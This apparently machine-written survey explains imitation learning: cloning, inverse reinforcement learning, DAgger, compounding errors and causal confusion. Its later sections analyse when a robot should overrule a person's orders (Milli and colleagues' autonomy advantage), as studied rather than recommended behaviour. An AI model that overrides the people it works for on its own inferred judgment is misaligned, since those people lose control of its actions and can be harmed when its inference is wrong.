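# When a learner should follow or overrule expert demonstrations

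## What it means to trust a demonstration

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from records of someone performing it, instead of from hand-written rules or long trial and error. The expert, or demonstrator, supplies the records, and the learner studies them and must then act. Experts are often human operators, but *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) also lists existing control programs, stores of historical data and mixtures of several sources. Any of these experts may perform badly, and most of the difficulty in the subject comes from experts that do, or from learners that cannot tell whether an expert is performing well.

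A driver goes to work every morning by a road that takes twenty minutes, although a shorter one would take twelve. A self-driving car has records of ten of these trips and must make the eleventh itself. Each record is a demonstration, or trajectory, which is a sequence of situations (junctions, times of day) with the action the driver took in each. The driver's habits amount to a policy, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The car needs its own policy. A reward function expresses a goal by scoring outcomes. For example, it might deduct one point for each minute of travel and further points for each speed bump. The records contain only situations and actions, not a reward function or any beliefs the driver had about the shorter road.

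### Target or evidence

The car can copy what the driver did on the ten mornings, or it can treat the mornings as evidence about what the driver wants. Behavioural cloning takes the first approach. Engineers train a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation, much as they would train a program to label photographs. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes the second. The learner looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour, then usually makes its own plan to score well on it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish asking how an expert solves a task from asking why the expert acts that way.

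Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a learner can clone an expert's decision rule from enough pairs of situations and actions without assuming that any of the actions were optimal. IRL does require some such assumption, because a learner can't infer a goal from behaviour without supposing how the two are linked. Once it has inferred a goal, the learner can act sensibly in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly. A clone may learn to turn right at a particular intersection but have no guidance at one the expert never visited, whereas a learner that has inferred a preference for higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can apply it to any street.

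Economists draw the same distinction. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which had taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past behaviour offered little guide to the effect of a tax cut. Researchers who estimated car owners' preferences under the old tax could still compute how the market would respond to a new one. Rawat and Rust also describe a 2024 project that they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning. It inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

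An *inverse agent* is a learner that infers the goal behind the expert's behaviour, then makes and follows its own plan to achieve it. The term is not standard. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) call such a system an IRL robot and contrast it with a "blindly obedient" one, though their robots receive orders rather than recorded demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) uses "IRL agent" for a system that only has to infer the reward. From here on, "learner" includes inverse agents.

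Such a learner may depart from the demonstrations without finding any fault in the expert. If the driver took the long way because her van was too tall for a low bridge on the shorter road, a learner in a small car should take the shorter road, though a clone would still go the long way. More generally, Gammelli and colleagues note that the best policy for the expert may not be the best for a learner with a different body or different capabilities.

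### An expert who is usually right

To learn about goals from behaviour that may contain mistakes, the learner needs a model of how the mistakes arise. The usual choice is the noisily rational expert, who chooses better actions more often, but not always:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\beta)}$$

$P(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and the denominator sums over all available actions so that the probabilities add up to one. $Q(s,a)$ is the value of the action, meaning the total reward expected from taking $a$ now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The higher the noise level $\beta$, the less differences in value affect the expert's choice. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the expert almost always takes the best action, and when $\beta$ is very large, the expert picks nearly at random.

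Suppose the driver cares only about time, so the long road has a value of −20 and the short road −12. She would take the long road on about 12% of mornings with $\beta = 4$ and about 38% with $\beta = 16$. No noise level raises this above 50%, so the chance of ten long trips in a row is at most about one in a thousand. A learner that relies on the formula and considers other goals will conclude from ten such trips that she wants something besides speed.

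That conclusion may be wrong, because she may falsely believe that the shorter road is still closed for repairs. The formula treats each morning's mistake as independent, but a false belief produces the same mistake every day, so the learner mistakes a steady error for a preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that the model is useful and has respectable theoretical justifications, but argues that accurate inference of human values needs richer accounts of how people fall short of rationality. Assuming a higher noise level reduces the error, because the rival goals then predict the behaviour about equally well and the learner stays unsure. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found in simulations and a user study that fitting the noise level to human data improved the inferred rewards even when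 people's errors were systematic. Still, no setting of $\beta$ will distinguish a driver with a false belief from a driver who likes the long road if the two behave identically.

Calling an expert's unusual choices "noise" assumes that they are mistakes. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, the same formula also describes a decision maker who never errs but sees things the observer does not. Suppose the driver took the shorter road on eight mornings and the long one on two. The choice probabilities would be the same whether she took the long road by mistake or because she had heard a traffic report. The learner should disregard those two choices if they were mistakes, but if she had heard a report, those were the mornings when copying her would have helped most.

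The original papers define $\beta$ in different ways. Milli and colleagues divide by it, as above, so a high $\beta$ means a more random expert. Many others multiply by it and call it a rationality parameter, so a high $\beta$ means a more reliable expert. These include Ghosal and colleagues, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns learning from people's comparisons of AI outputs. Rawat and Rust write $\sigma$ for the noise and use $\beta$ for the discount on future rewards. Confusing the conventions reverses practical advice. For example, Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring towards a low $\beta$, which means a high $\beta$ in the formula above.

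### Three separate doubts

On the eleventh morning, roadworks send the car to a junction that appears in none of the ten records, so it does not know what the driver *would do* there. This is a problem of coverage, which is how well the demonstrations include the situations and actions the learner will meet or consider. A clone can predict every recorded action and still fail when coverage is poor. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations that arise in use. The clone's own small errors also carry it into unfamiliar situations. More records from more places directly reduce the doubt about what the driver would do.

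Repeated demonstrations do less to resolve doubt about what the driver *wants*. A driver who takes the long road ten times might like the river view, dislike speed bumps, or want to pass the bakery, and ten more identical trips would fit all three explanations equally well. Behaviour alone never completely settles what the driver wants, but the car would learn more from seeing which road the driver takes on one morning when the bakery is shut.

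The car may also be uncertain whether the driver is *right*. Even if it knew that she wants only to arrive early, and had records from every junction in the city, she could still be mistaken about which road is shorter. Copying her more accurately would not help in that case. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that even perfect imitation of imperfect demonstrations can make performance worse. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (Jarne Ornia, 2025) considers experts who may be ineffective or compromised, and proposes ways for a learner to infer when to trust them. The driver's records alone cannot settle whether she is right, so the car needs a current map, a trial run, or some other evidence about the road itself.

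### Which way doubt should push the learner

A simple rule such as "depart from the expert when uncertain" is ambiguous until somebody specifies what the uncertainty is about. Suppose the shorter road saves eight minutes if the driver is avoiding it by mistake, but adds thirty if she has a good reason to avoid it. Let $p$ be the car's probability that she is mistaken. Departing from her route saves time on average only if $8p > 30(1-p)$, so $p$ must exceed about 79%.

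Suppose one car is nearly sure that the driver knows best, with $p$ at 5%, and then learns that she moved to the city last week, which raises its $p$ to 50%. Another is nearly sure of its own map, with $p$ at 95%, and then learns that the map is two years old, which lowers its $p$ to 50%. Both cars have become less certain, but doubt about the expert has moved the first towards departing, while doubt about its own inference has moved the second towards following. At these stakes both should take the long road, and a rule of departing whenever uncertain would make each car's trip eleven minutes longer on average.

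Some methods separate doubt about the expert from doubt about the learner's own estimates. In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner compares its estimates of the value of the expert's action and of its own, and gives the comparison less weight the less it trusts those estimates. The learner sees the situations the expert passed through but not the expert's actions, so it must guess the actions, and it limits the expert's influence where the guess is unreliable.

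Researchers who want a cautious default disagree about what it should be. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) offers a rule for choosing among training methods, based partly on the ratio of the expert's score to what a learner achieves unaided. When nobody has an estimate of that ratio, the rule treats the expert as poor, which the paper calls the conservative branch. Milli and colleagues want a robot with a doubtful model of its human to err on the side of obedience. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because the two settings involve different unknowns. In the first, the learner practises against a known reward and can discover by trial how good its own plan is, so the main unknown is how good the expert is. Milli's robot has to infer the reward from a person's orders, so the main unknown is whether it has understood that person.

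A learner that follows the expert by default risks over-trust, which means following where departing would have been better. One that departs by default risks the opposite error, over-distrust. In the driver's case, over-trust adds eight minutes every morning, and the car may never detect the error because it never observes how clear the shorter road was. Over-distrust adds thirty minutes to a single drive and is hard to miss. A designer who counts only the visible failures will therefore tend to push the learner towards the expert.

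A learner can follow an expert in some respects and overrule it in others. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a simulated test in which a small object must slide across a frozen lake, a third of it holes, to a goal on the other side. The expert steers along the shortest route, which passes right beside the holes, and doesn't allow for the ice, which deflects three in ten of its pushes sideways, so it never reaches the goal. A standard learner with no expert never leaves the start, and one that clones the expert before practising on its own also scores zero. The paper's learner keeps the expert's route but learns to steer clear of the holes, and it reaches the goal in 98.5% of attempts. An expert that always fails can therefore still be worth following for most of the route. However, this learner received a reward on reaching the goal,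 which showed when departing from the expert had worked. A learner that has only recorded demonstrations, such as a car with ten recorded mornings, has no such check.

Instead of following or departing from the demonstrations, a learner may be able to ask the expert. Gammelli and colleagues describe methods in which the learner estimates its confidence in each situation and, below a set threshold, requests the expert's action and adds the answer to its training data. These requests help in situations the demonstrations didn't cover, but they do little to correct an expert's mistake. Suppose a driver teaching a car takes a longer route because she wrongly thinks the shorter road is closed. If the car asks only which way to turn, she will send it the long way. If it asks why, she will mention the closure, and the car can check whether the road is open.

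## What copying the expert guarantees and where it fails

To train a behavioural clone, an engineer picks a class of candidate policies, such as every setting of a neural network of a given size, and searches for the policy that best predicts the expert's recorded actions. The usual measure of fit is the logarithmic loss, which sums $\log(1/p)$ over the records, where $p is the probability the policy assigned to the expert's actual action. A probability of 90% adds about 0.1 to the loss and a probability of 1% adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes count heavily. After training, the engineer puts the policy in control, with no reward and no further contact with the expert.

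Cloning can guarantee only that the learner does about as well as the expert. The guarantees that Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* hold for any expert, optimal or not, because they limit only the gap between the clone and the expert.

### How small errors grow

Held-out expert demonstrations test a policy trained to copy the expert only in situations the expert reached. When the policy is in control, its own errors lead it into other situations. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting losses can grow with the square of the task's length.

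Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the clone would choose a different action from the expert, averaged over the steps of the expert's own trajectories. Over a whole trajectory the expected number of disagreements is $T\varepsilon$, so the probability of at least one is no more than $T\varepsilon$. Before the first disagreement, the clone is exactly where the expert would have been. After it, the clone may be lost, and at worst it incurs the full cost on every step, which adds at most $T$. Multiplying the probability by the cost gives

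$$J(\text{clone}) - J(\text{expert}) \le T\varepsilon \times T = \varepsilon T^2$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost.

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the clone departs from the expert on at most 10% of trips and each departure spoils at most 100 steps, so the bound is an average of 10 spoiled steps per trip. If each error spoiled only its own step, the average would be 0.1. A clone can reach the bound of 10. Since $\varepsilon$ is an average over steps, a clone that errs on 10% of first steps and never again has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, and if the first step decides the whole trip, it spoils all 100 steps on 10% of trips. Errors spread evenly over the trip do less harm, because later ones have fewer steps left to spoil. The average is then about 4.9 if no error can be undone. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction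 to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous output, and their formula gives about 4.7 mistakes at the same values.

Many mistakes are easier to undo. A driver who misses a turn in a grid of streets can take the next one, whereas missing a motorway exit may add half an hour to the trip. Ross and colleagues prove that a learner's excess cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof extends the learner's control one step at a time, with the expert handling the remaining steps. Each extra step under the learner's control adds at most $u$, and only when the two disagree. With $u = 2$, the bound in the example falls from 10 to 0.2. However, $\varepsilon$ here is the error rate in situations the *learner*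 reaches, and cloning controls the error rate only in situations the expert reaches.

### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to reduce the learner's error rate in the situations it actually reaches. The expert demonstrates the task, and the engineer trains a clone on the demonstrations. The clone then performs the task, makes mistakes, and reaches situations that the demonstrations lack. The expert labels each of these with the action they would have taken, and the engineer adds the labels to the earlier data and retrains on all of it. After several rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best on a validation test. In early rounds, when the clone is still poor, the expert can share control to avoid labeling situations that a better clone would never reach.

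The number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to $T$. The theorem also assumes unlimited samples in every round and a policy in the class that can imitate the expert well in the situations visited. *Physical AI* points out that the theorem gives no guarantee for a fixed amount of data, and that the added labels help only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

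DAgger also collects more labels than plain cloning, which could explain its success. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) compares the two methods with equal numbers of labels on 511 cluttered scenes. With 26,373 labels each, cloning from the expert's situations succeeded 66.7% of the time, and DAgger, which uses labels on situations the learner itself reached, succeeded 87.8%. With 111,555 labels each, cloning reached 78.8% and DAgger 90.7%. Most of DAgger's gain came in the first round of corrections, and the later improvements were small enough to be due to chance.

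Human experts find this kind of labelling awkward. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that when control keeps switching between the policy and a person, the system oscillates and the person struggles to give useful corrections. Some variants let the person decide when to take over, and others ask for help only when the learner is unsure.

Disagreement-regularised imitation needs no further labelling, provided the learner can practise. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) trains several clones on the same demonstrations. The clones tend to agree where the data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement is a rough sign that the learner is in a situation the demonstrations don't cover well. Suppose five clones give "turn left" probabilities of 88%, 90%, 90%, 91% and 91% at a familiar junction, a variance of about 0.0001. At an unfamiliar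 junction they give 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%, a variance of 0.1. As the learner practises, it is penalised for actions whose variance exceeds a threshold set from the demonstrations and rewarded for the others. It also keeps training on the original demonstrations.

This kind of penalty teaches the learner to return to familiar situations without demonstrations of recovery. Brantley and colleagues prove that the losses grow only linearly with $T$ in favourable cases, and their learner matched or beat cloning on Atari games and simulated robots. The method is weak where the clones share a bias, because they may all choose the same wrong action in a situation none of them was trained on. It also penalises unfamiliar shortcuts as much as unfamiliar mistakes, so it suits a designer who has already decided to follow the expert.

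### When interaction is worth its cost

For over a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument for interactive methods. Foster and colleagues weakened it by examining whole trajectories. The older analysis estimates the average error per step from $n$ demonstrations, then multiplies by $T^2$. They instead bound the probability that a clone trained with the logarithmic loss departs from the expert *anywhere* on a trajectory, and show that this probability does not depend on $T$. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they obtain

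$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{clone}) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $R$ is the largest possible total, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 5\%$, the clone loses less than 0.85% of the largest possible reward, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn a reward, $R$ grows with $T$, so the loss grows linearly instead of quadratically.

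The bound $\varepsilon T^2$ is still correct, but it can greatly overstate the loss. If a clone's errors all fall in the same few trips, adding up their probabilities step by step counts each bad trip many times. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the clone's relative shortfall did not grow as they lengthened the task. They also prove that no method, interactive or not, can improve on linear growth across all such problems, even when single mistakes can be corrected with little loss.

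These results assume that the policy class contains the expert's policy and stays moderate in size as the task gets longer. If the learner fits a separate rule for every step, the quadratic growth returns, and DAgger can still help in that case. An expert who acts partly at random is also harder to copy, and in the worst case the number of demonstrations needed grows as $T^2$.

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, recover an advantage for interaction by counting the cost of individual labels. Foster and colleagues count complete trajectories, so an interactive learner is charged for a label at every step. Li and Zhang's learner runs its current policy, asks the expert about one randomly chosen situation and updates at once. Its guarantee beats cloning's when an interactive label costs much less than $R/u$ times as much as a recorded one, where $R$ is the total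 reward at stake and $u$ is the most reward that one mistake can lose. If $R$ is 100 and $u$ is 5, for instance, that limit is 20. On simulated robots, the learner matched or surpassed cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, although it gained less on the easier ones.

Interaction can also help a learner that is too simple to reproduce the expert. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) observe that an expert may choose arbitrarily among equally good actions, and a clone wastes capacity predicting those choices. Their method only needs a function class that contains the expert's value function, which gives the total reward to expect after each action. They prove that no learner restricted to recorded demonstrations can learn efficiently under this weaker assumption, though their own method's guarantee requires many more queries as the task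 gets longer. In four simulated tasks, cloning and DAgger did well when the learner's network was as wide as the expert's 64 units and got worse as it shrank, while the new method still performed well with two units.

Other learners cannot reproduce the expert, however large their networks. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but cannot get to the halfway point. Such a learner must make some mistakes, and it needs practice to discover which ones are serious. The paper shows that the learner should not start its practice only from situations in the expert's demonstrations, since it may never reach them. Practice is more useful when it starts from situations that a good policy within the learner's abilities would reach, and a designer can find some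 of those in records of less skilled performers.

Compounding errors return in a more severe form when actions are continuous. A clone can choose exactly the expert's move in chess, but it will never match a steering angle to the last decimal place, so the probability of exact agreement is useless as a measure. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems in which any smooth, deterministic clone makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. An error of 0.001 that grows by 10% a step reaches about 14 after a hundred steps. This can happen even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. The clone has too little data to tell which of two possible systems it is controlling, and imitating the expert well enough for one makes the other unstable. In the paper's simulation, applying no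 control eventually worked better than every learned policy.

The result also applies to inverse reinforcement learning if the learner cannot practise, so inferring the expert's goal does not avoid the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues find two partial remedies. A clone may commit to several actions at a time, or choose actions at random in a way that varies strongly with the situation, as many current robot policies do. Cloning also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both committed action sequences and deliberately varied demonstrations. But if the system is unstable to begin with, no method can solve some problems from ordinary demonstrations alone.

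### Practising against an inferred reward

A learner that can practise but cannot question the expert may use the demonstrations to construct a reward. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) compares this approach with cloning in ALFWorld, a text game in which a language model does household chores by typing commands. The expert model had 8 billion parameters and the learner had 3 billion. Both methods used 10,000 expert demonstrations, and the clone trained directly on them. The other learner, InversePRM, started from a policy about as good as the clone and played the game itself. A scoring model learned to rate the expert's moves above the learner's, and the learner then trained to earn higher scores without moving too far from its previous policy. Choudhury ran this cycle twice, without giving the learner feedback on whether it had completed a chore.

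| Learner or expert | Success on unfamiliar tasks | Tasks completed out of 134 |
|---|---|---|
| Clone | 63.4% | 85 |
| InversePRM, one cycle | 82.8% | 111 |
| InversePRM, two cycles | 86.6% | 116 |
| Expert | 91.0% | 122 |

The paper gives the number of test tasks as 134 in one place and 136 in another, but only 134 fits the percentages. On a test of this size, the six-task gap between InversePRM and the expert could be chance, but the 31-task gap between InversePRM and the clone is much too large to be. Choudhury attributes the larger gap to the clone's inability to recover once it strays from the expert's path, which InversePRM has practised doing. The results by chore are consistent with this. The two methods did equally well at fetching one object, but on chores with two objects the clone succeeded 29% of the time and InversePRM 65%.

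InversePRM practised in the game and the clone did not, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of inferring a reward. A third learner, which practised with the game's real results instead of expert demonstrations, nearly matched InversePRM, reaching 85.8% after two cycles. However, it needed 70,000 attempts and had reached only 73.9% after one cycle. The inferred reward therefore seems to have made practice faster and possible without a success signal, but much of the gain over cloning probably came from practice itself. Practising against a learned score can also make a learner worse. In one run of the method that used real results, the learned score kept rising while actual success fell from 82% to 70%, because the learner had found moves that the scoring model overrated.

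### When the expert knows more than the learner

Copying can fail badly even when the expert is perfect and the learner has unlimited data. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a game called PoisonedDoors. In the version with four doors, the first has a combination lock and always pays 1. The other three open freely. One of them, chosen at random each round, pays 2, and the other two pay −2. The expert always earns 2 because it knows which door pays 2, but the learner doesn't know which one it is.

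From the learner's point of view, the expert opens each unlocked door in a third of the rounds, for no visible reason. The best possible prediction is one third for each, and a clone that acts on it expects

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2) + \tfrac{2}{3}(-2) = -\tfrac{2}{3}$$

With $N$ doors the expected payoff is $-2(N-3)/(N-1)$, so with ten doors it is about −1.56. A learner that entered the code every time would earn 1. Weihs and colleagues prove that cloning always averages the expert's actions over whatever the learner cannot see, and they call the resulting difference between the two policies the *imitation gap*. The guarantees of Foster and colleagues do not apply, because no policy in the learner's class depends on hidden information. Corrections from DAgger would not help either, since the expert would keep pointing to doors that the learner cannot tell apart. Even correctly inferring the expert's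 goal would not be enough, because no demonstration shows the code or what lies behind the locked door.

Averaging can also remove the exploration a learner needs. In another of their examples, a goal lies at one end of a corridor and only the expert can see which end. A sensible learner would walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. But the expert goes left half the time and right half the time, so the clone picks a direction at random on every step. If an end becomes visible only nine steps from the middle, the sensible learner takes nine steps to see one and the clone takes 81 on average.

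A common remedy is to clone first and then practise with a reward. In PoisonedDoors that is worse than practising from the start, because the learner must first unlearn its habit of opening the free doors and then hit on the code by luck. ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues propose, decides between imitation and reward in each situation. Its training loss is

$$w(s)\,L_{\text{imitation}} + (1 - w(s))\,L_{\text{reward}}, \qquad w(s) = e^{-\alpha d(s)}$$

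To find the weight $w(s)$, ADVISOR trains an auxiliary clone on only the learner's observations. The distance $d(s)$ measures how far this clone's predictions are from the expert's action, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. If the clone gives the expert's action a probability of 99%, $d(s)$ is about 0.01, and with $\alpha = 4$ the weight on imitation is about 96%. At the unlocked doors, the clone gives each door a probability of one third, so $d(s)$ is $\log 3$, the weight on imitation drops to about 1%, and the learner relies almost entirely on the reward.

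Weihs and colleagues tested ADVISOR on thirteen tasks, including grid puzzles, cooperative games and navigation through simulated homes. They report that it outperformed imitation alone, reward alone and fixed combinations of the two, and that it could succeed even when some of the expert's advice was corrupted. ADVISOR needs a reward and an expert available during training, and it measures whether the learner can *reproduce* an action, not whether the action is good. An expert who makes the same mistake every time is easy to predict, so ADVISOR would give that mistake nearly full weight.

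### Misleading evidence in the records

Giving the learner more information can make copying less safe. Suppose a car's camera can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A clone may learn to brake when the light is on, a rule that predicts the recorded actions very well. On the road, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone never brakes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) calls this error causal confusion and shows that a clone with more information can predict held-out records better yet perform worse.

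The driver's previous action can mislead a clone in the same way. If the driver brakes once in a hundred-step trip and holds the pedal for ten steps, her action changes only twice. A policy that repeats the last action would match her about 98% of the time, but it would never start braking. So high accuracy on the records is weak evidence that a clone has learned why the expert acts.

De Haan and colleagues train one policy that can work with many subsets of its inputs, then use a few expert queries or trial runs to find the subset that performs best. The demonstrations alone cannot identify that subset, because braking for the light and braking for the pedestrian fit them equally well. Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, instead train the clone to discard information that reveals only the previous action. This requires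 the designer to know in advance which cue is misleading. DAgger can break the false link without that knowledge, because the expert will label "brake" when the car has failed to brake and the light is off.

Ortega and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the Foundations*, describe a related failure in sequence models, the family that includes language models. These models predict each item from everything before it, including their own earlier outputs. Suppose the driver takes the long road only on the two mornings in ten when the radio reports a jam on the shorter one. A clone without a radio takes the long road at random on 20% of mornings. When it then reaches a side street leading back to the shorter road, it looks at its own first turn and treats the turn as if the driver had made it:

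$$P(\text{jam} \mid \text{driver turned}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{jam} \mid \text{clone turned}) = 0.2$$

The clone acts as if it were certain of a jam and stays on the long road, although its turn was a coin toss and so wasn't evidence about traffic. Ortega and colleagues call such errors self-delusions. They solve this by treating the learner's own actions as interventions, which change the world but reveal nothing about what the expert knew. What the learner sees afterwards, such as an empty road, still counts as evidence. An engineer can train a model to make this distinction by letting it act and then asking an expert who knows the hidden facts what they would have done next.

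*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy et al., 2022) extends this remedy to tasks in which the hidden facts gradually become clear. It proves that learners that train on their own trajectories can recover from poor early guesses, whether or not they can query an expert, while clones tend to repeat them. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a consistent result in planning under uncertainty. With the same budget of 4,000 simulated episodes, DAgger improved meaningfully on cloning mainly when the expert had full information, and only marginally with the other experts.

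## When overruling a fallible expert pays

A learner that copies an expert perfectly repeats all of the expert's mistakes. A learner that infers the expert's goal can correct some of them, but it may also change choices that were right. Milli and colleagues work out when the corrections outweigh the new errors for a robot that receives orders from a person.

In each round of their model, the person orders one of several actions, and the robot carries out that action or another. They share the goal of a high reward, but only the person knows the reward function, which is a weighted sum of an action's features. If the action is taking a road, the features might be the travel time, the number of speed bumps and whether the road passes a bakery. The robot can see the features but has to learn the weights from the person's orders, which are noisily rational. The robot's actions don't affect later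 rounds, so planning ahead or experimenting has no benefit.

*Obedience* is the probability that the robot carries out the order. The *autonomy advantage* is the average reward it gains by using its own judgement instead of obeying:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})\right]$$

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. If a robot overrules a driver one morning in ten and saves her eight minutes each time, its advantage averages 0.8 minutes a morning. A robot that overrules good orders has a negative advantage.

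An order, like a demonstration, shows which action a person would choose in a given situation, so a robot can learn from past orders in the same way. But an order always concerns the present situation, while a learner with only recorded demonstrations has to predict what the expert would do now. If the demonstrations don't cover similar situations well, the learner may have nothing to follow. The results about orders therefore carry over best to situations that the demonstrations cover well.

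### Why a perfect expert should be followed

Suppose the robot knows that the person never errs. It can then discard every candidate reward under which any order so far, including the current one, would have been a mistake. Under each remaining candidate $R_i$, the current order $o$ is at least as good as any alternative $a$. Let $p_i$ be the robot's probability for candidate $i$ after seeing the orders. Multiplying each inequality $R_i(o) \ge R_i(a)$ by $p_i$ and adding them up gives

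$$\sum_i p_i R_i(o) \;\ge\; \sum_i p_i R_i(a)$$

If the expert's choice is at least as good as any alternative under every candidate goal, no alternative has a higher expected reward, so the robot should obey even if it never finds out which goal is true. For example, a car may not be able to tell whether a driver takes the long road for the river view, the smoother surface or the bakery. If the long road is worth 2 minutes more to her than the short one under the first goal, 5 under the second and 9 under the third, its average advantage is between 2 and 9 minutes whatever the probabilities. A learner that guards against the worst candidate instead of averaging should also follow her, since the long road is better under all three goals.

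The proof also holds for recorded demonstrations if whole policies replace single actions. But the expert and the learner must have the same options in the same environment, so the proof doesn't cover an expert who drives a tall van and a learner who drives a small car.

Milli and colleagues also prove the converse, that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never errs. If she sometimes errs, the robot eventually learns her goal well enough to recognise a bad order.

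### Why a correct learner gains on average

When the person sometimes errs, the best robot computes the expected reward of every action, given the history $h$ of orders so far, and takes the action that scores highest. The ordered action is one of the options, so

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}[R(a) \mid h] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[R(o) \mid h]$$

This inequality holds for every possible history, so it also holds on average, and the autonomy advantage cannot be negative. The same reasoning applies to clones, because a learner with the same records could compute any action that a clone computes from them. If the learner's probabilities are correct and it does the calculation exactly, it can't do worse on average than any clone trained on the same data.

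The guarantee does not extend to each particular person. Suppose that the short road is worth eight minutes more to a driver who cares only about time, and the long road is worth eight minutes more to one who loves the view. A car estimates that 80% of drivers care only about time, and its first order is to take the long road. With a noise level of $\beta = 16$, the order lowers the probability that this driver cares only about time to just 71%, so the car overrules it. Over many drivers, overruling this order gains an average of about 3.3 minutes each time, but a driver who wanted the view loses the equivalent of eight minutes.

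### Why obedience falls

A person's first order provides most of the robot's information about her goal. After a hundred orders, one more hardly changes the robot's estimate, so the robot is more likely to treat a surprising order as a mistake. Suppose the car initially assigns equal probability to the two kinds of driver, and $\beta$ is 4. If the first order is for the long road, the car assigns an 88% probability that the driver likes the view, and obeys. If the same order comes after five for the short road, the car still assigns a probability above 99.9% that she cares only about time, and overrules the order.

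In the long run, the robot obeys only when the order is right. A noisier person gives it more mistakes to correct, but each of her orders reveals less about her goal. The example shows both effects for a driver who cares only about time:

| | $\beta = 4$ | $\beta = 16$ |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for the worse road | 12% | 38% |
| Obedience in the long run | 88% | 62% |
| Most the car can gain per morning | 0.95 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
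| Mornings of average evidence needed for 95% confidence | 2 | 24 |

Overruling the noisier driver would therefore eventually bring about three times the benefit, but the car takes twelve times as long to understand her. If the car will serve her for only a week, overruling her brings little benefit.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions, ten features and $\beta = 2$, drawing the features and their weights at random. Their robot estimated the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that made the observed orders most probable, without using a prior. It earned more than an obedient robot, and its advantage rose towards the maximum as its obedience fell. With a noisier person, the advantage rose more slowly but ended higher.

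### Missing features, extra features and the wrong noise level

The simulated robot did well because it knew which features mattered. When Milli and colleagues removed some of these features, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than if it had obeyed every order. A car that doesn't know about the bakery can explain the driver's detours only by time and speed bumps. If these can't explain a detour, the car treats it as a mistake and corrects it.

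Adding irrelevant features, by contrast, made the robot obey more than it would have with the correct list, because it had more ways to explain each order as sensible. It still did better than it would have by obeying blindly, and it eventually reached the maximum advantage because it could learn to give the extra features no weight. A designer who is unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

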